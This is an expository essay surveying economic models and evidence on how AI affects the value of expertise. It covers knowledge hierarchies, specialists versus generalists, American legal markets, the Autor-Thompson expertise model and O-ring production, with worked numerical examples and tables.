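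### Garicano's model of experts and rare problems

Garicano set out the standard model of how firms use expertise in a 2000 paper, *Hierarchies and the Organization of Knowledge in Production*. Ide and Talamàs (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy*, build on later versions of it, in which people differ in how much they know. It works as follows:

1. Each person comes across problems of varying difficulty. Someone with knowledge *z*, a number between 0 and 1, can solve a share *z* of them.
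2. People cannot tell in advance who will be able to solve a problem, so they have to try it first.
3. A person who fails can ask someone who knows more. Helping takes up a fraction *h* of the helper's time, whether or not the helper succeeds.
4. Firms therefore put less knowledgeable people on the problems as they arrive. These "workers" solve the common ones and pass the rare ones up to "solvers", who do nothing else.

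Suppose workers can solve 80 per cent of problems, a solver can solve 95 per cent, and each request for help takes a fifth of the solver's time. Each worker passes on one problem in five, which uses 4 per cent of the solver's time, so one solver can support 25 workers. Together they solve 23.75 of every 25 problems. If the solver worked on separate problems instead of helping, the workers would solve 20 and the solver 0.95, a total of 20.95.

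The solver's extra knowledge lets the group solve 3.75 more problems, about four times as many as it would add if the solver worked alone. Experts are well paid in this model because they share their knowledge with many people and don't spend time on routine work, but their time limits how many people they can help. A firm in the model would not train everyone to the expert's level because most workers would rarely use the extra knowledge.

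### Adding AI to the hierarchy

Ide and Talamàs model AI agents that can acquire tacit knowledge, as people do, but that a firm can copy across all the compute it can afford. They assume that all the agents have the same knowledge and that compute is plentiful compared with human time. The results depend on how much the agents know and whether they can work on problems alone.

If agents can work alone but know only as much as ordinary workers, the best solvers switch to supervising agents. The least knowledgeable people then lose, because they compete with AI for routine work and the solvers who used to help them are now supervising agents, which leaves them relying on people who know less. Some of the more knowledgeable workers become solvers. The most knowledgeable people gain, since they can apply their expertise to as many agents as they have time to help.

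If the agents know as much as solvers, the least knowledgeable people gain too, because they can take hard problems to AI cheaply. The weakest solvers have to return to routine work. The most knowledgeable people still do well, because agents handle routine work for them. The people in between, who used to know enough for others to consult them as experts, probably lose.

If technical limits or the law restrict AI to giving advice, it helps the least knowledgeable people most, because it does not compete with them for routine work. The advice is also cheap, because a firm that owns the compute cannot earn anything with it unless people take the advice, so those people keep most of the gain. The most knowledgeable people benefit least, because AI competes with them as an adviser and gives them no routine labour to supervise.

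A numerical example shows the size of the difference. In *The Economics of Superabundant AI*, Garicano (2025) values each solved problem at 1 and shows that, as long as there are more problems than compute to work on them, a unit of compute costs what it could earn by working alone. Suppose AI can solve 95 per cent of problems, a novice 50 per cent and an expert 99 per cent, and that helping takes a fifth of a helper's time, as before.

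| | Novice earns | Expert earns |
|---|---|---|
| No AI, each working alone | 0.50 | 0.99 |
| AI only advises, and compute is free | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| AI works alone, and compute costs 0.95 | 0.86 | 4.00 |

When AI only advises, both people work on problems directly, and the novice takes the ones that are too hard to AI. The novice then solves 95 per cent of problems, and the expert's years of study add only four percentage points. When AI works alone, the novice has to pay about 0.10 for the compute used in helping. The expert can supervise 100 agents because each passes on only 5 per cent of its problems. Together they solve 99 problems and the compute costs 95, which leaves 4 for the expert.

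The case for generalists therefore depends on AI remaining an adviser. Total output is higher when AI can work alone, so a government that restricted AI to advice would reduce inequality but also slow growth. Ide and Talamàs think the difference between AI that advises and AI that works alone also explains why some studies find that AI helps the least skilled workers most, while others find that it complements skilled workers and replaces the rest.

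The least knowledgeable do worse still if AI can work alone and there is more compute than there are problems to work on. Compute then costs nothing, everyone who knows less than AI is out of work, and most income goes to whoever owns the problems worth solving, such as a firm with customers. Garicano argues that firms can prevent this by finding new problems. If a solved problem is worth 1, it costs 0.30 to turn a vague need into a clear task that AI can attempt and someone can check, and AI solves 95 per cent of such tasks, then firms profit from creating more of them until the price of compute reaches 0.65. People's time then has a price again.

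AI agents at Anthropic already do much of their work without close direction. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August 2026 they were working six hours for every hour that employees worked. Even staff outside technical roles would need half their working week to read everything their agents produced, so people's attention limits how much the company can use, like the solver's time in Garicano's model. But Anthropic's hiring managers now put more weight on judgement and autonomy relative to technical expertise in a field. This fits the generalist view better than the prediction that the most knowledgeable people will gain, unless judgement is now the scarcest part of expertise.

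The hierarchy model is an imperfect test of the claim about generalists, because it ranks people on a single scale of knowledge. It has no separate fields, so a tax lawyer and a surgeon differ only in how many problems they can solve. It also assumes that workers know when they have failed, but a novice who gets a plausible but wrong answer from AI may not know to ask an expert. Xu, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI and Organizational Structure in the Knowledge Economy*, find in their own model that the benefits depend mainly on keeping such errors rare. Autor has a similar worry about young professionals, and warns of the "illusion of competence" (quoted in Lichtenberg, 2026, *The economist behind the ‘China shock’ says AI is a paradoxical ‘skill-disequalizer’*).

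### Specialists at the edge of what is known

Two other models distinguish between using existing knowledge and working out something new, and specialists survive in both. In *A Model of the Babbage Firm*, Gans (2025) represents possible questions as points on a line, a few of which already have answers. Generalists look up the known answers and estimate those in between, with some error. Specialists reason out an answer on the spot, which costs more. When specialists gather around one known answer, the boundary between their questions and the generalists' moves as demand changes, but it does not disappear. Specialists may also write down what they discover, which takes time now but lets generalists take over more questions later, while specialists work on new ones.

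Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2025), in *Genius on Demand*, apply the same picture to powerful AI. "Routine" workers, such as a paralegal applying precedent, extend what is known, and "geniuses", such as a physician diagnosing an unusual case, work out the answer for themselves. If *d* is the distance of a question from the nearest known answer, the values of the answers are

- routine worker: 1 − d/q, and nothing beyond the distance q
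- human genius: 1 − ηd²
- AI genius: 1 − η_AI d²

The numbers η and η_AI measure how quickly the cost of new thinking rises with distance. The paper assumes that η_AI is at least as large as η, so the best people are never worse than AI. The advantage of a human genius over AI is then (η_AI − η)d², which grows with distance. Setting q = 0.4, η = 1 and η_AI = 2 gives these values:

| Distance from a known answer | Routine worker | AI genius | Human genius |
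|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.75 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| 0.4 | 0 | 0.68 | 0.84 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.75 |

The few human geniuses should take the questions furthest from existing knowledge, where they add 0.25 instead of 0.01, and AI should take the rest. Organisations may not reassign routine workers' tasks at first, but once they do, AI displaces those workers completely if η_AI is no more than 1/q², which is 6.25 here. In this model, generalists who look things up lose out and specialists become even more specialised. Agrawal and colleagues also include a manager who answers no questions but knows which kind of worker should get each one, a role that a human generalist might fill.

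Specialists survive at the frontier on the assumption, expressed in η_AI, that AI is worse than people at new thinking. If AI were better, its advantage would be largest on the questions furthest from existing knowledge, and people would do best on closer ones. Mathematics already gives some reason to doubt the assumption. About a year after the paper appeared in September 2025, a model solved a Millennium Prize problem that people had failed to solve for decades. The assumption may hold for longer in fields where answers take longer to check.

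*From Model Design to Organizational Design* (2025) cites research in which generalists do well in slow-moving fields, because they combine ideas from different areas, while specialists have an edge in fast-moving ones, because they can absorb new knowledge sooner. AI might therefore help generalists most in slow-moving fields, though there will be fewer of these if AI also speeds up discovery.

### American law as a test

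The generalist argument should apply well to law, since much legal work consists of reading and writing documents. Garicano and Hubbard (2009) found in *Specialization, Firms, and Markets* that lawyers in larger markets are more likely to work in firms that specialise in one field, mainly in fields that deal with disputes. Garicano has since argued that AI may erode specialists' cost advantage and lead clients to do more of the work in-house.

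*AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work* (Zhang, Esposito and Yang, 2026) checks whether this is happening. It considers people who represent themselves in court, companies that employ their own lawyers, and companies that move work from expensive law firms to cheaper ones. All three authors work for micro1, which publishes three of the legal AI benchmarks used in the paper. The results on courts, employment and revenue come from other sources.

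People with a legal problem can hire a lawyer, represent themselves or drop the matter. Suppose a lawyer costs $10,000 and wins 60 per cent of cases, while someone without a lawyer wins 30 per cent and spends $4,000 worth of effort on drafting. Representing oneself is then the best choice for claims worth between about $13,300 and $20,000. If AI halves the drafting effort, the range widens to between about $6,700 and $26,700. Some of the new self-represented litigants would otherwise have hired a lawyer, and others would have dropped the matter.

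From 2005 to 2022, between 9.5 and 12.1 per cent of civil cases in 89 federal court districts, excluding prisoners' petitions, involved someone without a lawyer. The share rose to 14.5 per cent in the 2024 fiscal year and 16.8 per cent in 2025. Zhang and colleagues compared these cases with prisoners' petitions in the same districts, because a new filing fee or a change in a court's record-keeping should affect both groups. By 2025 the share had risen 6.6 percentage points more in the non-prisoner cases, or 5.7 points after adjusting for earlier trends. Prisoners are an imperfect comparison group because about nine in ten already represented themselves, so their share had little room to rise. An analysis of changes in odds, which partly allows for this, still shows a large increase.

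The differences between types of case support the idea that AI helped with the drafting. The share of plaintiffs without a lawyer rose from 26 to 38 per cent in civil rights cases, where they have to write a complaint, but hardly changed in intellectual property cases. California's small claims courts, which use a one-page form, had no increase. The rise also coincided with the spread of ChatGPT, although other gradual changes could have done so too.

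It is not clear that these litigants have taken work from lawyers. Between 2022 and 2025 the number of self-represented cases grew by 86 per cent, but the number with lawyers also grew by 21 per cent. Household spending on legal services in 2025 was 12 per cent above its pre-2020 trend, after inflation. The paper also mentions evidence that courts dismiss AI-assisted complaints more often.

Companies decide whether to employ their own lawyers for a type of work by comparing costs. Zhang and colleagues write the number of hours a year above which it pays a company to do the work itself as

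q* = F / (p_o − c)

where F is the yearly fixed cost of keeping the knowledge in-house, p_o is the outside price of an hour's work and c is the cost of doing an hour's work internally. AI can change all three, as in this example:

| | F | p_o | c | Threshold q* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | $300,000 | $500 | $200 | 1,000 hours |
| AI halves the fixed cost | $150,000 | $500 | $200 | 500 hours |
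| Outside firms then cut their price | $150,000 | $300 | $200 | 1,500 hours |

A company that needs 800 hours of specialist work a year would buy it at first, bring it in-house once AI had lowered the fixed cost, and go back to buying it when outside firms used AI to cut their prices. Who does the work therefore depends on whether clients or specialists gain more from cheaper knowledge.

American employment data show no clear sign that generative AI has moved lawyers from law firms to clients. The share of privately employed lawyers who work outside law firms rose from 22.8 per cent in 2010 to 28.7 per cent in 2019, before generative AI, and was 29.0 per cent in 2024. Industries that used more AI did not hire more of their own lawyers. One possible reason is that AI could not yet complete long legal tasks reliably. In October 2026, the best model still passed only about a quarter of them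 on one strict test. The data also stop in 2024, before most companies had capable AI agents.

A legal department that uses AI may do more with the same staff, so work can move in-house without lawyers moving too. An essay from the Harvard Law School Center on the Legal Profession cites a 2025 survey in which 65 per cent of corporate legal departments had deliberately kept work in-house over the past two years. Only 37 per cent expected to spend more on outside lawyers, down from 58 per cent. Birjandi and Zadeh (2026), in *AI Is Coming for the Economic Consulting Industry*, also expect work to shift to clients' own staff in economic consulting, where firms supply experts for commercial lawsuits. Specialists would still do the work after such a shift, but for a different employer.

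The most expensive law firms have so far done well. The 100 highest-earning American firms increased their revenue by 13 per cent in 2025. In a separate survey, 50 of them billed only 0.1 per cent more hours but raised their rates by about 9 per cent. Hours grew faster at midsize firms, by about 5 per cent in the second half of the year. Top firms' standard rates were above $1,000 an hour, compared with about $600 elsewhere, and clients have been moving routine and moderately complex matters to the cheaper firms.

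Zhang and colleagues suggest why a top law firm that loses work could charge more for the work it keeps. Some clients leave quickly when prices rise, while others will pay almost anything for a lawyer they trust with an important case. In the simplest version of their model, a firm's best markup over its costs is one divided by its clients' average sensitivity to price. If half of a firm's work has a sensitivity of 0.002 per dollar and half has 0.006, the best markup is $250 an hour. If AI helps cheaper firms win the price-sensitive work until it is only a fifth of the top firm's total, the top firm does less work, but its best markup rises to about $357 an hour.

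The firm's average rate could also rise because cheap work had left, even if nobody's price went up, and the paper cannot distinguish this from a price increase. It also cannot show that AI caused the shift. Clients were moving work between firms before generative AI, and large firms were already working fewer hours on tax and patents in 2022 than in 2019. Firms that earn less per lawyer report using AI more, which would make sense if they were trying to win work from the top firms. Either way, a client who moves a contract from a $1,000 lawyer to a $600 one is still paying a lawyer.

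## The case that automation changes which expertise is scarce

Top American law firms may be charging more because their routine work has gone elsewhere, leaving them the cases for which clients most want an expert. Autor and Thompson (2025) argue in *Expertise* that something similar happens to whole occupations. When machines take over the easy parts of a job, the knowledge needed for the rest becomes more valuable, but when they take over the hard parts, more people can do the job and its pay falls. On this view, automation makes some skills obsolete and others scarcer.

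### How removing a task changes pay

Autor and Thompson rank tasks by difficulty and assume that anyone who can do a hard task can also do every easier one. Each job is a bundle of tasks that one person must do together. For example, most professionals claim their own travel expenses, because only the traveller knows what each receipt was for. Every job also includes generic tasks that anyone can do, such as greeting customers or packing light boxes, and Autor and Thompson assume that machines cannot do these. Once a machine can do one of the other tasks, nobody needs the expertise for it.

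The hardest task left in a job decides who can enter it. Suppose a job consists of four tasks, which 80, 60, 40 and 20 per cent of workers can do:

| | Share of workers able to do each remaining task | Share who qualify for the job |
|---|---|---|
| No automation | 80%, 60%, 40%, 20% | 20% |
| A machine takes the easiest task | 60%, 40%, 20% | 20% |
| A machine takes the hardest task | 80%, 60%, 40% | 40% |

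If a machine takes over the easiest task, workers spend more time on the harder ones and produce more, so their pay rises. If it takes over the hardest task, twice as many people qualify for the job, and competition from the newcomers lowers pay even though each worker produces more.

Autor and Thompson also say that fewer people qualify once the easy tasks have gone, but this does not strictly follow from their assumptions. If everyone in the job could already do its hardest task, removing an easy one excludes nobody, as the table shows. In the formal model, employment in such a job stays constant and falls only relative to jobs that automation has opened up. The number of workers can shrink only if the job once had room for people who did mostly the easy part, such as clerks who spent their days filing, as many real jobs probably did.

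In the formal model, machines take over the easiest tasks first, then progressively harder ones. Pay in a job rises as machines approach its hardest task. Once they can do that task, pay drops suddenly to the wage anyone can earn. As in Restrepo's model, high and rising pay therefore doesn't prove that an occupation is safe. Automation always raises total output in the model, but it always leaves someone worse off.

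Many other models of automation are based on how many tasks a job loses, not how hard those tasks are. In these models, a job that loses tasks needs fewer workers, so its pay and employment tend to fall together unless higher productivity makes up for the loss. Studies of "exposure" to AI often make a similar assumption when they treat a job as threatened because machines could do a large share of it. In Autor and Thompson's model, a change in the expertise a job requires affects how many people can do it, which pushes pay and employment in opposite directions.

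### Two kinds of clerk

In 1980, accounting clerks and inventory clerks both did a lot of work that followed fixed rules, and computers later took over much of it. Autor and Thompson give these figures, with hourly pay adjusted for inflation:

| | 1980 | 2018 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accounting clerks, employment | 1.62 million | 1.11 million | −32% |
| Accounting clerks, hourly pay | $13.07 | $18.17 | +39% |
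| Inventory clerks, employment | 0.54 million | 1.48 million | +175% |
| Inventory clerks, hourly pay | $14.30 | $12.43 | −13% |

Accounting software took over filing and basic arithmetic, which left accounting clerks with harder work such as reconciling accounts that did not match. Inventory systems and handheld scanners took over the trained work of tracking stock and calculating prices, which left inventory clerks mainly counting and stocking shelves. Inventory clerks earned more than accounting clerks in 1980 but about a third less by 2018. Average American pay rose by roughly a quarter over the period, so relative to other workers, accounting clerks gained only about a tenth and inventory clerks lost about three-tenths.

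Changes in expertise are probably not the whole explanation. If easier entry had been the only change for inventory clerks, employers would have had to nearly triple their number in response to a 13 per cent fall in pay. The growth of online retail probably created many of the jobs. Autor and Thompson acknowledge that employment of accounting clerks may also have fallen because companies need only a certain amount of bookkeeping, so clerks who work faster put others out of work. Their model rules this out by assuming that when a service gets cheaper, customers buy so much more of it that total spending rises.

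The same occupation can also lose expertise and later regain it. Amazon's inventory systems removed much of the thinking from warehouse work. The company now plans to replace more than half a million warehouse jobs with robots over the coming decades. Autor and Thompson expect this could make the remaining jobs scarcer, more technical and better paid.

### Testing the model on 303 occupations

To test the model, Autor and Thompson needed a measure of expertise that did not depend on anyone's opinion of a job. They reasoned that people use specialised words when plain ones would take too long and the listener will understand. Economists may say "elasticity" to each other but would explain the idea to a stranger in ordinary words. Expert words should therefore be rare and appear mostly in writing about particular subjects. "Pernicious" is also rare, but it is a weaker sign of expertise because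 it appears in writing about law, medicine, literature and much else.

They took scores for 140,000 words from a guide to American school and college texts and adjusted them using a list of words that ten-year-olds know. They then averaged the scores across the words in each task description and the tasks in each job, using descriptions from two US government databases, the *Dictionary of Occupational Titles* of 1977 and its successor, O\*NET, in 2018. The scores show how far each job is from the average, in standard deviations. Proofreaders score −0.41 and electricians 0.91.

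The two databases often describe the same task differently, so Autor and Thompson matched tasks using a language model that represents meanings as numbers. They counted a 1977 task with no close match in 2018 as removed, and a 2018 task with no close match in 1977 as added. File clerks lost about 13 per cent of their tasks, including punching data onto cards. The removed tasks scored −1.55 on average and the whole job 0.22, so removing them raised the job's score by 0.13 × (0.22 + 1.55), or about 0.23. Adding a new task with a very low score, typing file numbers into a computer, then lowered it by about 0.28.

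The analysis covers 303 occupations that together include nearly all American workers. From 1980 to 2018, jobs that became more expert gained pay and lost workers relative to others:

| Change in a job | Pay | Employment |
|---|---|---|
| Expertise rises by 0.1 standard deviations, number of tasks unchanged | +1.8% | −5.1% |
| Number of tasks rises by 10%, expertise unchanged | +3.3% | +14% |

Expertise and the number of tasks each had their own effect, which supports both kinds of model. Removing easy tasks and adding hard ones were both associated with higher pay. For employment, the evidence comes mostly from removed tasks, and the estimates for added tasks are too imprecise to show much.

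Although the effects are consistent, changes in expertise account for only about 4 per cent of the differences in pay growth between occupations and about 2 per cent of the differences in employment growth. Expertise explains much more about the level of pay. Jobs requiring one standard deviation more expertise paid about 16 per cent more in 1980 and about 31 per cent more in 2018. After allowing for workers' education, the premium was 14 per cent in 1980 and 17 per cent in 2018. Computers therefore took over many expert tasks without reducing the overall reward for expertise.

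These patterns alone do not show that automation caused the changes, because a job's tasks can change for many reasons. Autor and Thompson therefore looked at routine tasks, which follow explicit rules and so were the easiest for computers to take over. They used the language model GPT-4.1 to identify these tasks. Routine tasks made up half of all tasks in 1977, two-thirds of those removed by 2018, and a sixth of those added. Autor and Thompson then calculated how each occupation's expertise score would have changed if it had lost all its routine tasks. They predicted that the score would rise for 173 occupations and fall for 127. Relative pay rose in the occupations where they predicted more expertise and fell where they predicted less.

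This test is less convincing on employment. With all the occupations included, it shows no clear link between predicted expertise and the number of jobs. The expected link appears only after Autor and Thompson exclude telephone operators, office machine operators and two groups of factory machine operators. Employment in these occupations collapsed, almost certainly through a mix of automation and foreign trade. The exclusion matters because these occupations fit the model worst. The model assumes that every job keeps some tasks that only people can do, but machines can sometimes take over nearly the whole job.

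The measure also has weaknesses. Dental assistants score 2.11 and computer scientists 1.33, although computer scientists earn more than twice as much. Managers with higher scores earn slightly less, probably because descriptions such as "prepare plans" are too vague to show what managers know. Old words such as "mop" can look expert because they have become rare. Comparing the same job at two dates cancels out some of these errors. However, the model is about the hardest task in a job and the data measure the average task, so a job's score could rise without the job becoming harder to enter.

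The data also track occupations rather than individual workers. When pay in an occupation falls, its existing workers may be earning less, or employers may have hired less skilled people at lower wages. Autor and Thompson think both happened but cannot confidently separate the two. They call their evidence "illustrative rather than definitive", which seems right. It is good evidence that the difficulty of the lost tasks matters, but it is too imprecise to forecast what will happen to a particular profession.

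### Programmers, doctors and nurse practitioners

To apply the model to AI, Autor and Thompson ask which of a worker's tasks AI takes over. The effect can differ between people who do similar work, because a task such as proofreading is expert work for an editorial assistant but not for a professor. For the same reason, they predict that AI coding tools will raise the pay of senior programmers and lower that of juniors, since writing standard code is a chore for seniors but the most expert work that juniors do.

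The model also predicts that the number of junior programmers may grow, because people who know what they want to build but lack deep technical skill could enter the field. A model that only counts lost tasks would predict fewer junior jobs as well as lower pay, so hiring data can help decide between the two models. The prediction for senior programmers depends on AI being worse at design than at writing code. If AI learns to do both well, senior programmers will lose their premium too.

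Autor and Thompson expect that doctors' pay may fall if AI does diagnosis well, since it is one of doctors' expert tasks. Nurse practitioners, who are nurses with advanced training, could earn more if the law let them make diagnoses too. Patients would also benefit, especially in rural areas that struggle to attract specialists. Under the model, the effect on a particular doctor depends on the hardest task that remains, so surgeons, who would still have to operate, should lose less than doctors who mainly diagnose.

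### Winners and losers in the same job

Ranking everyone on a single scale hides differences between people who do the same job. A lawyer may be excellent at drafting documents and poor with clients, while a colleague is the opposite. In *Job Transformation, Specialization, and the Labor Market Effects of AI*, Freund and Mann (2025) model each worker as having a separate skill level for each kind of task. In their model, pay depends on the average of these skills, weighted by how much each task matters in the job. When a machine takes over one task, the remaining tasks get more weight.

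Ignoring effects that are the same for everyone in the occupation, the change in the logarithm of a worker's pay is

change = a × (S − s)

Here a is the automated task's weight in the job, s is the worker's skill at that task, and S is the worker's average skill at the remaining tasks. Suppose that documents make up 40 per cent of a lawyer's job and clients 60 per cent, and that a lawyer with a skill of zero at both earns $50 an hour:

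| | Skill with documents | Skill with clients | Pay before | Pay after AI takes over documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lawyer A | 1.0 | 0.5 | $101 | $82 |
| Lawyer B | 0.2 | 1.0 | $99 | $136 |

The two lawyers earned almost the same before automation, and they would score alike on any measure of exposure. Lawyer A's pay then falls by nearly a fifth, while lawyer B's rises by more than a third.

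Freund and Mann can't observe these skills directly, so they infer them from a long-running American survey of people's occupations and wages. For example, economists and software engineers both write code, but economists also write prose. If someone has done both jobs, Freund and Mann can estimate the person's coding skill from the engineering wage, and then their writing skill from the economist's wage. They group about 19,000 detailed tasks into 38 categories and estimate how skills in them vary across the workforce. They then simulate what would happen if AI fully automated processing and analysing records, the category most exposed to language models.

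Average pay rises in the occupations that depend most on this work, such as financial clerks, but the people who already held those jobs are worse off on average. Those who chose the work because they were good with records leave for their next-best occupation and take large pay cuts. Colleagues who are better at dealing with customers or coordinating others stay and earn more. The largest gains go to newcomers whose weakness with records had previously kept them out.

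The same mechanism applied to earlier automation, but Freund and Mann expect AI to reshuffle workers more, because people differ more in their ability to process information than in the manual skills that industrial robots replaced. Their simulation may exaggerate this movement. Workers in the model can switch occupations freely, so only 18 per cent stay in theirs from one year to the next, compared with 63 per cent in the survey. The model also assumes that workers never learn new skills and that the prices of what they produce don't change.

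A revised version, Freund and Mann (2026), lets prices respond. In this version, moderate exposure to AI benefits workers on average and high exposure harms them, though the effects vary widely within each occupation. Social skills become more valuable and analytical skills less valuable, and low earners gain more than high earners.

AI can also make a task easier without removing it from the job. Althoff and Reichardt (2026), in *Task-Specific Technical Change and Comparative Advantage*, call this "simplification" and model it alongside automation. In their middle scenario for AI progress, average pay rises by 28 per cent, and the ratio of 90th-percentile to 10th-percentile pay falls by 24 per cent. Simplification causes most of this narrowing, because it lets less skilled people do jobs they could not do before. As with the inventory clerks, the occupations that gain the most jobs are often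 those whose relative pay falls the most.

Althoff and Reichardt's model is less favourable to expertise than Autor and Thompson's account, because the reward for skill falls overall. Verbal skills lose the most value, while manual and mathematical skills keep much of theirs. Among university subjects, law and philosophy lose value, while engineering and architecture gain. Workers in the model learn by doing tasks that are slightly too hard for them, so they also gain less skill from easier tasks. The figures depend heavily on the assumptions. When Althoff and Reichardt add the cost of adopting AI, which is higher for less skilled workers, the rise in average pay shrinks from 28 per cent to 0.3 per cent. The narrowing of pay is more robust, as the ratio between high and low earners still falls by 15 per cent.

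### New kinds of expertise

The "lump of labour fallacy" is the mistaken belief that there is a fixed amount of work, so a machine that does some of it must leave less for people. Autor and Thompson think people now make the same mistake about knowledge, which they call the "lump of expertise fallacy". People who make this mistake assume that there is only so much new expertise to master, so people will run out of valuable things to know as AI learns the existing fields.

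New specialised jobs have continued to appear. US statistical agencies did not recognise web designers before 1990, sommeliers before 2010 or data scientists before 2018. More than half as many Americans now work in data science as in farming, fishing and forestry. Most forecasters miss such jobs because they consider which work machines will take over but not which jobs new technology will make possible, just as aircraft created the need for aircraft crews. Autor and Thompson cite the economist Erik Brynjolfsson's point that if the ancient Greeks had automated all their work, they would still have had no flight, telecommunications or penicillin.

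In 2018, 60 per cent of workers were in specialties that had appeared since 1940, so older specialties must have lost about 1.2 per cent of their share of employment each year on average. Autor and Thompson suggest that new work in the AI era might include guiding AI systems, interpreting their output for particular situations and deciding which problems they should solve.

Their other argument against the fallacy is that economists usually worry that there is too much to learn, as with Jones's "burden of knowledge". This shows that people will not soon run out of things to learn, but employers may still not pay them for what they know, because AI might learn new fields more cheaply than people can.

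### Objections

The most serious objection is that Autor and Thompson designed the model for partial automation. It explains what happens to the rest of a job after machines take over some of it, but explains little about what happens if they take over all of it. Autor and Thompson accept this, and separately consider a future in which human labour loses all its scarcity value. The model avoids that outcome by assuming that machines cannot do generic tasks, such as packing boxes. Robots that could do these tasks would remove this protection from the least skilled workers, who depend on it in the model.

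Even partial automation may work differently with AI. Most of the tasks that disappeared between 1977 and 2018 were routine, and for many professionals routine tasks were the easy ones. AI can learn tacit skills from examples, so it can also take over the hard parts of a professional's job. If it mostly takes over the hard parts, more occupations will follow the path of inventory clerks than of accounting clerks. Early factories similarly displaced skilled artisans and left people with simple, gruelling work, and about fifty years passed before working-class living standards began to rise.

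Another objection is that the people who benefit from new expertise are usually not the ones whose old expertise lost value. Autor and Thompson doubt that radiologists whose diagnostic skill AI has surpassed will become AI researchers. Workers who change occupation after losing a job often earn less for a long time, because their old expertise no longer has a market. An American programme for workers displaced by foreign trade paid half the difference between their old and new wages, up to a limit. Eligible workers found work about three months sooner and earned about $18,000 more over four years, not counting the payments. But they did not move back up to better jobs any faster than others, so the programme reduced their losses without replacing their lost expertise.

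Autor and Thompson concede that new expertise may not appear quickly enough, or be accessible enough, to make up for what AI displaces. If AI removed the value of a fifth of existing specialties in ten years, replacing them in that time would require new specialties to appear at nearly twice the average pace since 1940. New expertise might also stay scarce for less time. People used to have years to profit from a new specialty before anyone could program a computer to do the work. An AI system might need only a few years of records from the specialty's first practitioners, and could then compete with everyone who trained after them.

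## The case that experts stay necessary because tasks depend on one another

AI could learn most of an expert's tasks and still leave the expert with a well-paid job if a failure in any one part of the work spoils the rest. Autor and Thompson argue that pay depends on how hard the remaining tasks are. Other economists focus on how closely the tasks depend on one another, and expect this dependence to keep people in many expert jobs even after AI does much of the work.

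### The O-ring model

The space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart in 1986 after a rubber seal called an O-ring failed. In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer named a theory of production after the O-ring, in which a product takes many steps and its value depends on their qualities multiplied together. The economist Alex Imas, in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, compares such work to cooking, where following most of a recipe is not good enough.

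Suppose a consulting firm earns $1,000 for a report only if all five steps go right. An expert gets each step right 80 per cent of the time, so a report earns $328 on average ($1,000 × 0.8^5). AI then learns the first four steps. The table shows how much the firm gains if the expert improves at the fifth.

| Who does the first four steps | Average earnings if the expert gets the fifth step right 80% of the time | If the expert gets it right 90% of the time | Gain |
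|---|---|---|---|
| The expert, right 80% of the time on each | $328 | $369 | $41 |
| AI, right 99% of the time on each | $768 | $865 | $96 |
| AI, right 70% of the time on each | $192 | $216 | $24 |

Reliable AI more than doubles the value of improving the last step, and unreliable AI cuts it by two-fifths. Autor made the general point in 2015, when he wrote that better automation of some steps "increases the value of the remaining human links in the production chain" (quoted in *Artificial Intelligence and work*, a 2022 review of research).

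Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, add that automation also frees the expert's time. In their model, a worker divides *h* hours among *n* tasks, and the quality of each task is *a* times the hours the worker gives it. A firm can rent machines that do a task at a fixed quality, θ. If machines do *k* of the tasks, output is

θ^k × (ah / (n − k))^(n − k)

Suppose a worker has 10 hours and five tasks, and *a* is 1. The machines have a quality of 2, the same quality the worker achieves by spending two hours on each task.

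| Tasks done by machines | Worker's hours on each remaining task | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 32 |
| 1 | 2.5 | 78 |
| 2 | 3.3 | 148 |
| 3 | 5 | 200 |
| 4 | 10 | 160 |
| 5 | none | 32 |

Output rises at first, even though the machines are no better than the worker, because the worker spends more time on the remaining tasks. Gans and Goldfarb call this the "focus" mechanism. With four tasks automated, output stays above its original level as long as the machines' quality is at least 1.34, about a third below the worker's.

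Replacing the worker at the last task cuts output from 160 back to 32. To avoid that loss, a machine would need a quality of 10, which a person reaches by doing only that task all day. A test in which AI matches ordinary professionals at a task therefore doesn't show that it can replace someone who now specialises in it.

Firms may also adopt AI in jumps, automating nothing for years and then several tasks together. For example, if each machine costs $50, a firm loses money on one machine that adds $46 of output, but profits from three that together add $168. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* finds similar jumps, but attributes them to the order of steps in a workflow rather than to the worker's time.

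Gans and Goldfarb conclude that measures of exposure to AI overstate job losses when tasks depend on one another. But their model may overstate how much output rises when workers focus on the tasks left to them, because it assumes that quality rises in proportion to the time spent on a task. If quality rose only with the square root of time, automating four of five tasks with machines as good as the worker would multiply output by 2.2 instead of 5.

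### More productive experts, but perhaps fewer of them

Higher productivity can still shrink a profession if customers buy little more of its work, as may have happened with accounting clerks. The outcome depends on the elasticity of demand, which is the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by 1 per cent. If output per worker grows by a factor *g* and prices fall in proportion, the number of workers changes by a factor of

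g^(e − 1)

where *e* is the elasticity. Doubling productivity turns 100 jobs into about 71 if *e* is 0.5 and into about 141 if *e* is 1.5. Demand for tax returns is probably inelastic, meaning that *e* is below 1, since households file one a year however little an accountant charges. Demand for legal advice may be more elastic, since many people with a legal problem now do without a lawyer.

Imas expects firms to try hardest to automate jobs with few tasks. If a firm spends $10 million to automate one of a worker's 20 tasks, it must still employ the worker for the other 19. If it spends the same money to automate a worker's only remaining task, it saves the entire wage. Imas therefore worries more about American truck drivers than about management consultants, although consultants score higher on measures of exposure to AI. Driving makes up most of a long-haul driver's work, while consultants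 combine research, analysis, presentations and dealing with clients.

### Weak and strong bundles

Firms sometimes keep a job whole even when AI can do part of it. *Weak Bundle, Strong Bundle* (Garicano, Li and Wu, 2026) models a job with two tasks. AI can either assist a person who does both, or do one task alone while the person does the other. The better choice depends on how much it costs to separate the tasks.

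Suppose each of a lawyer's cases needs three hours of drafting and two hours of advising the client. If AI does the drafting alone, the lawyer has to spend time catching up on the case before advising the client.

| How the firm uses AI | Lawyer's hours per case | Cases in a 40-hour week |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 5 | 8 |
| AI assists, halving the drafting time | 3.5 | 11.4 |
| AI drafts alone, and the lawyer needs half an hour to catch up | 2.5 | 16 |
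| AI drafts alone, and the lawyer needs two hours to catch up | 4 | 10 |

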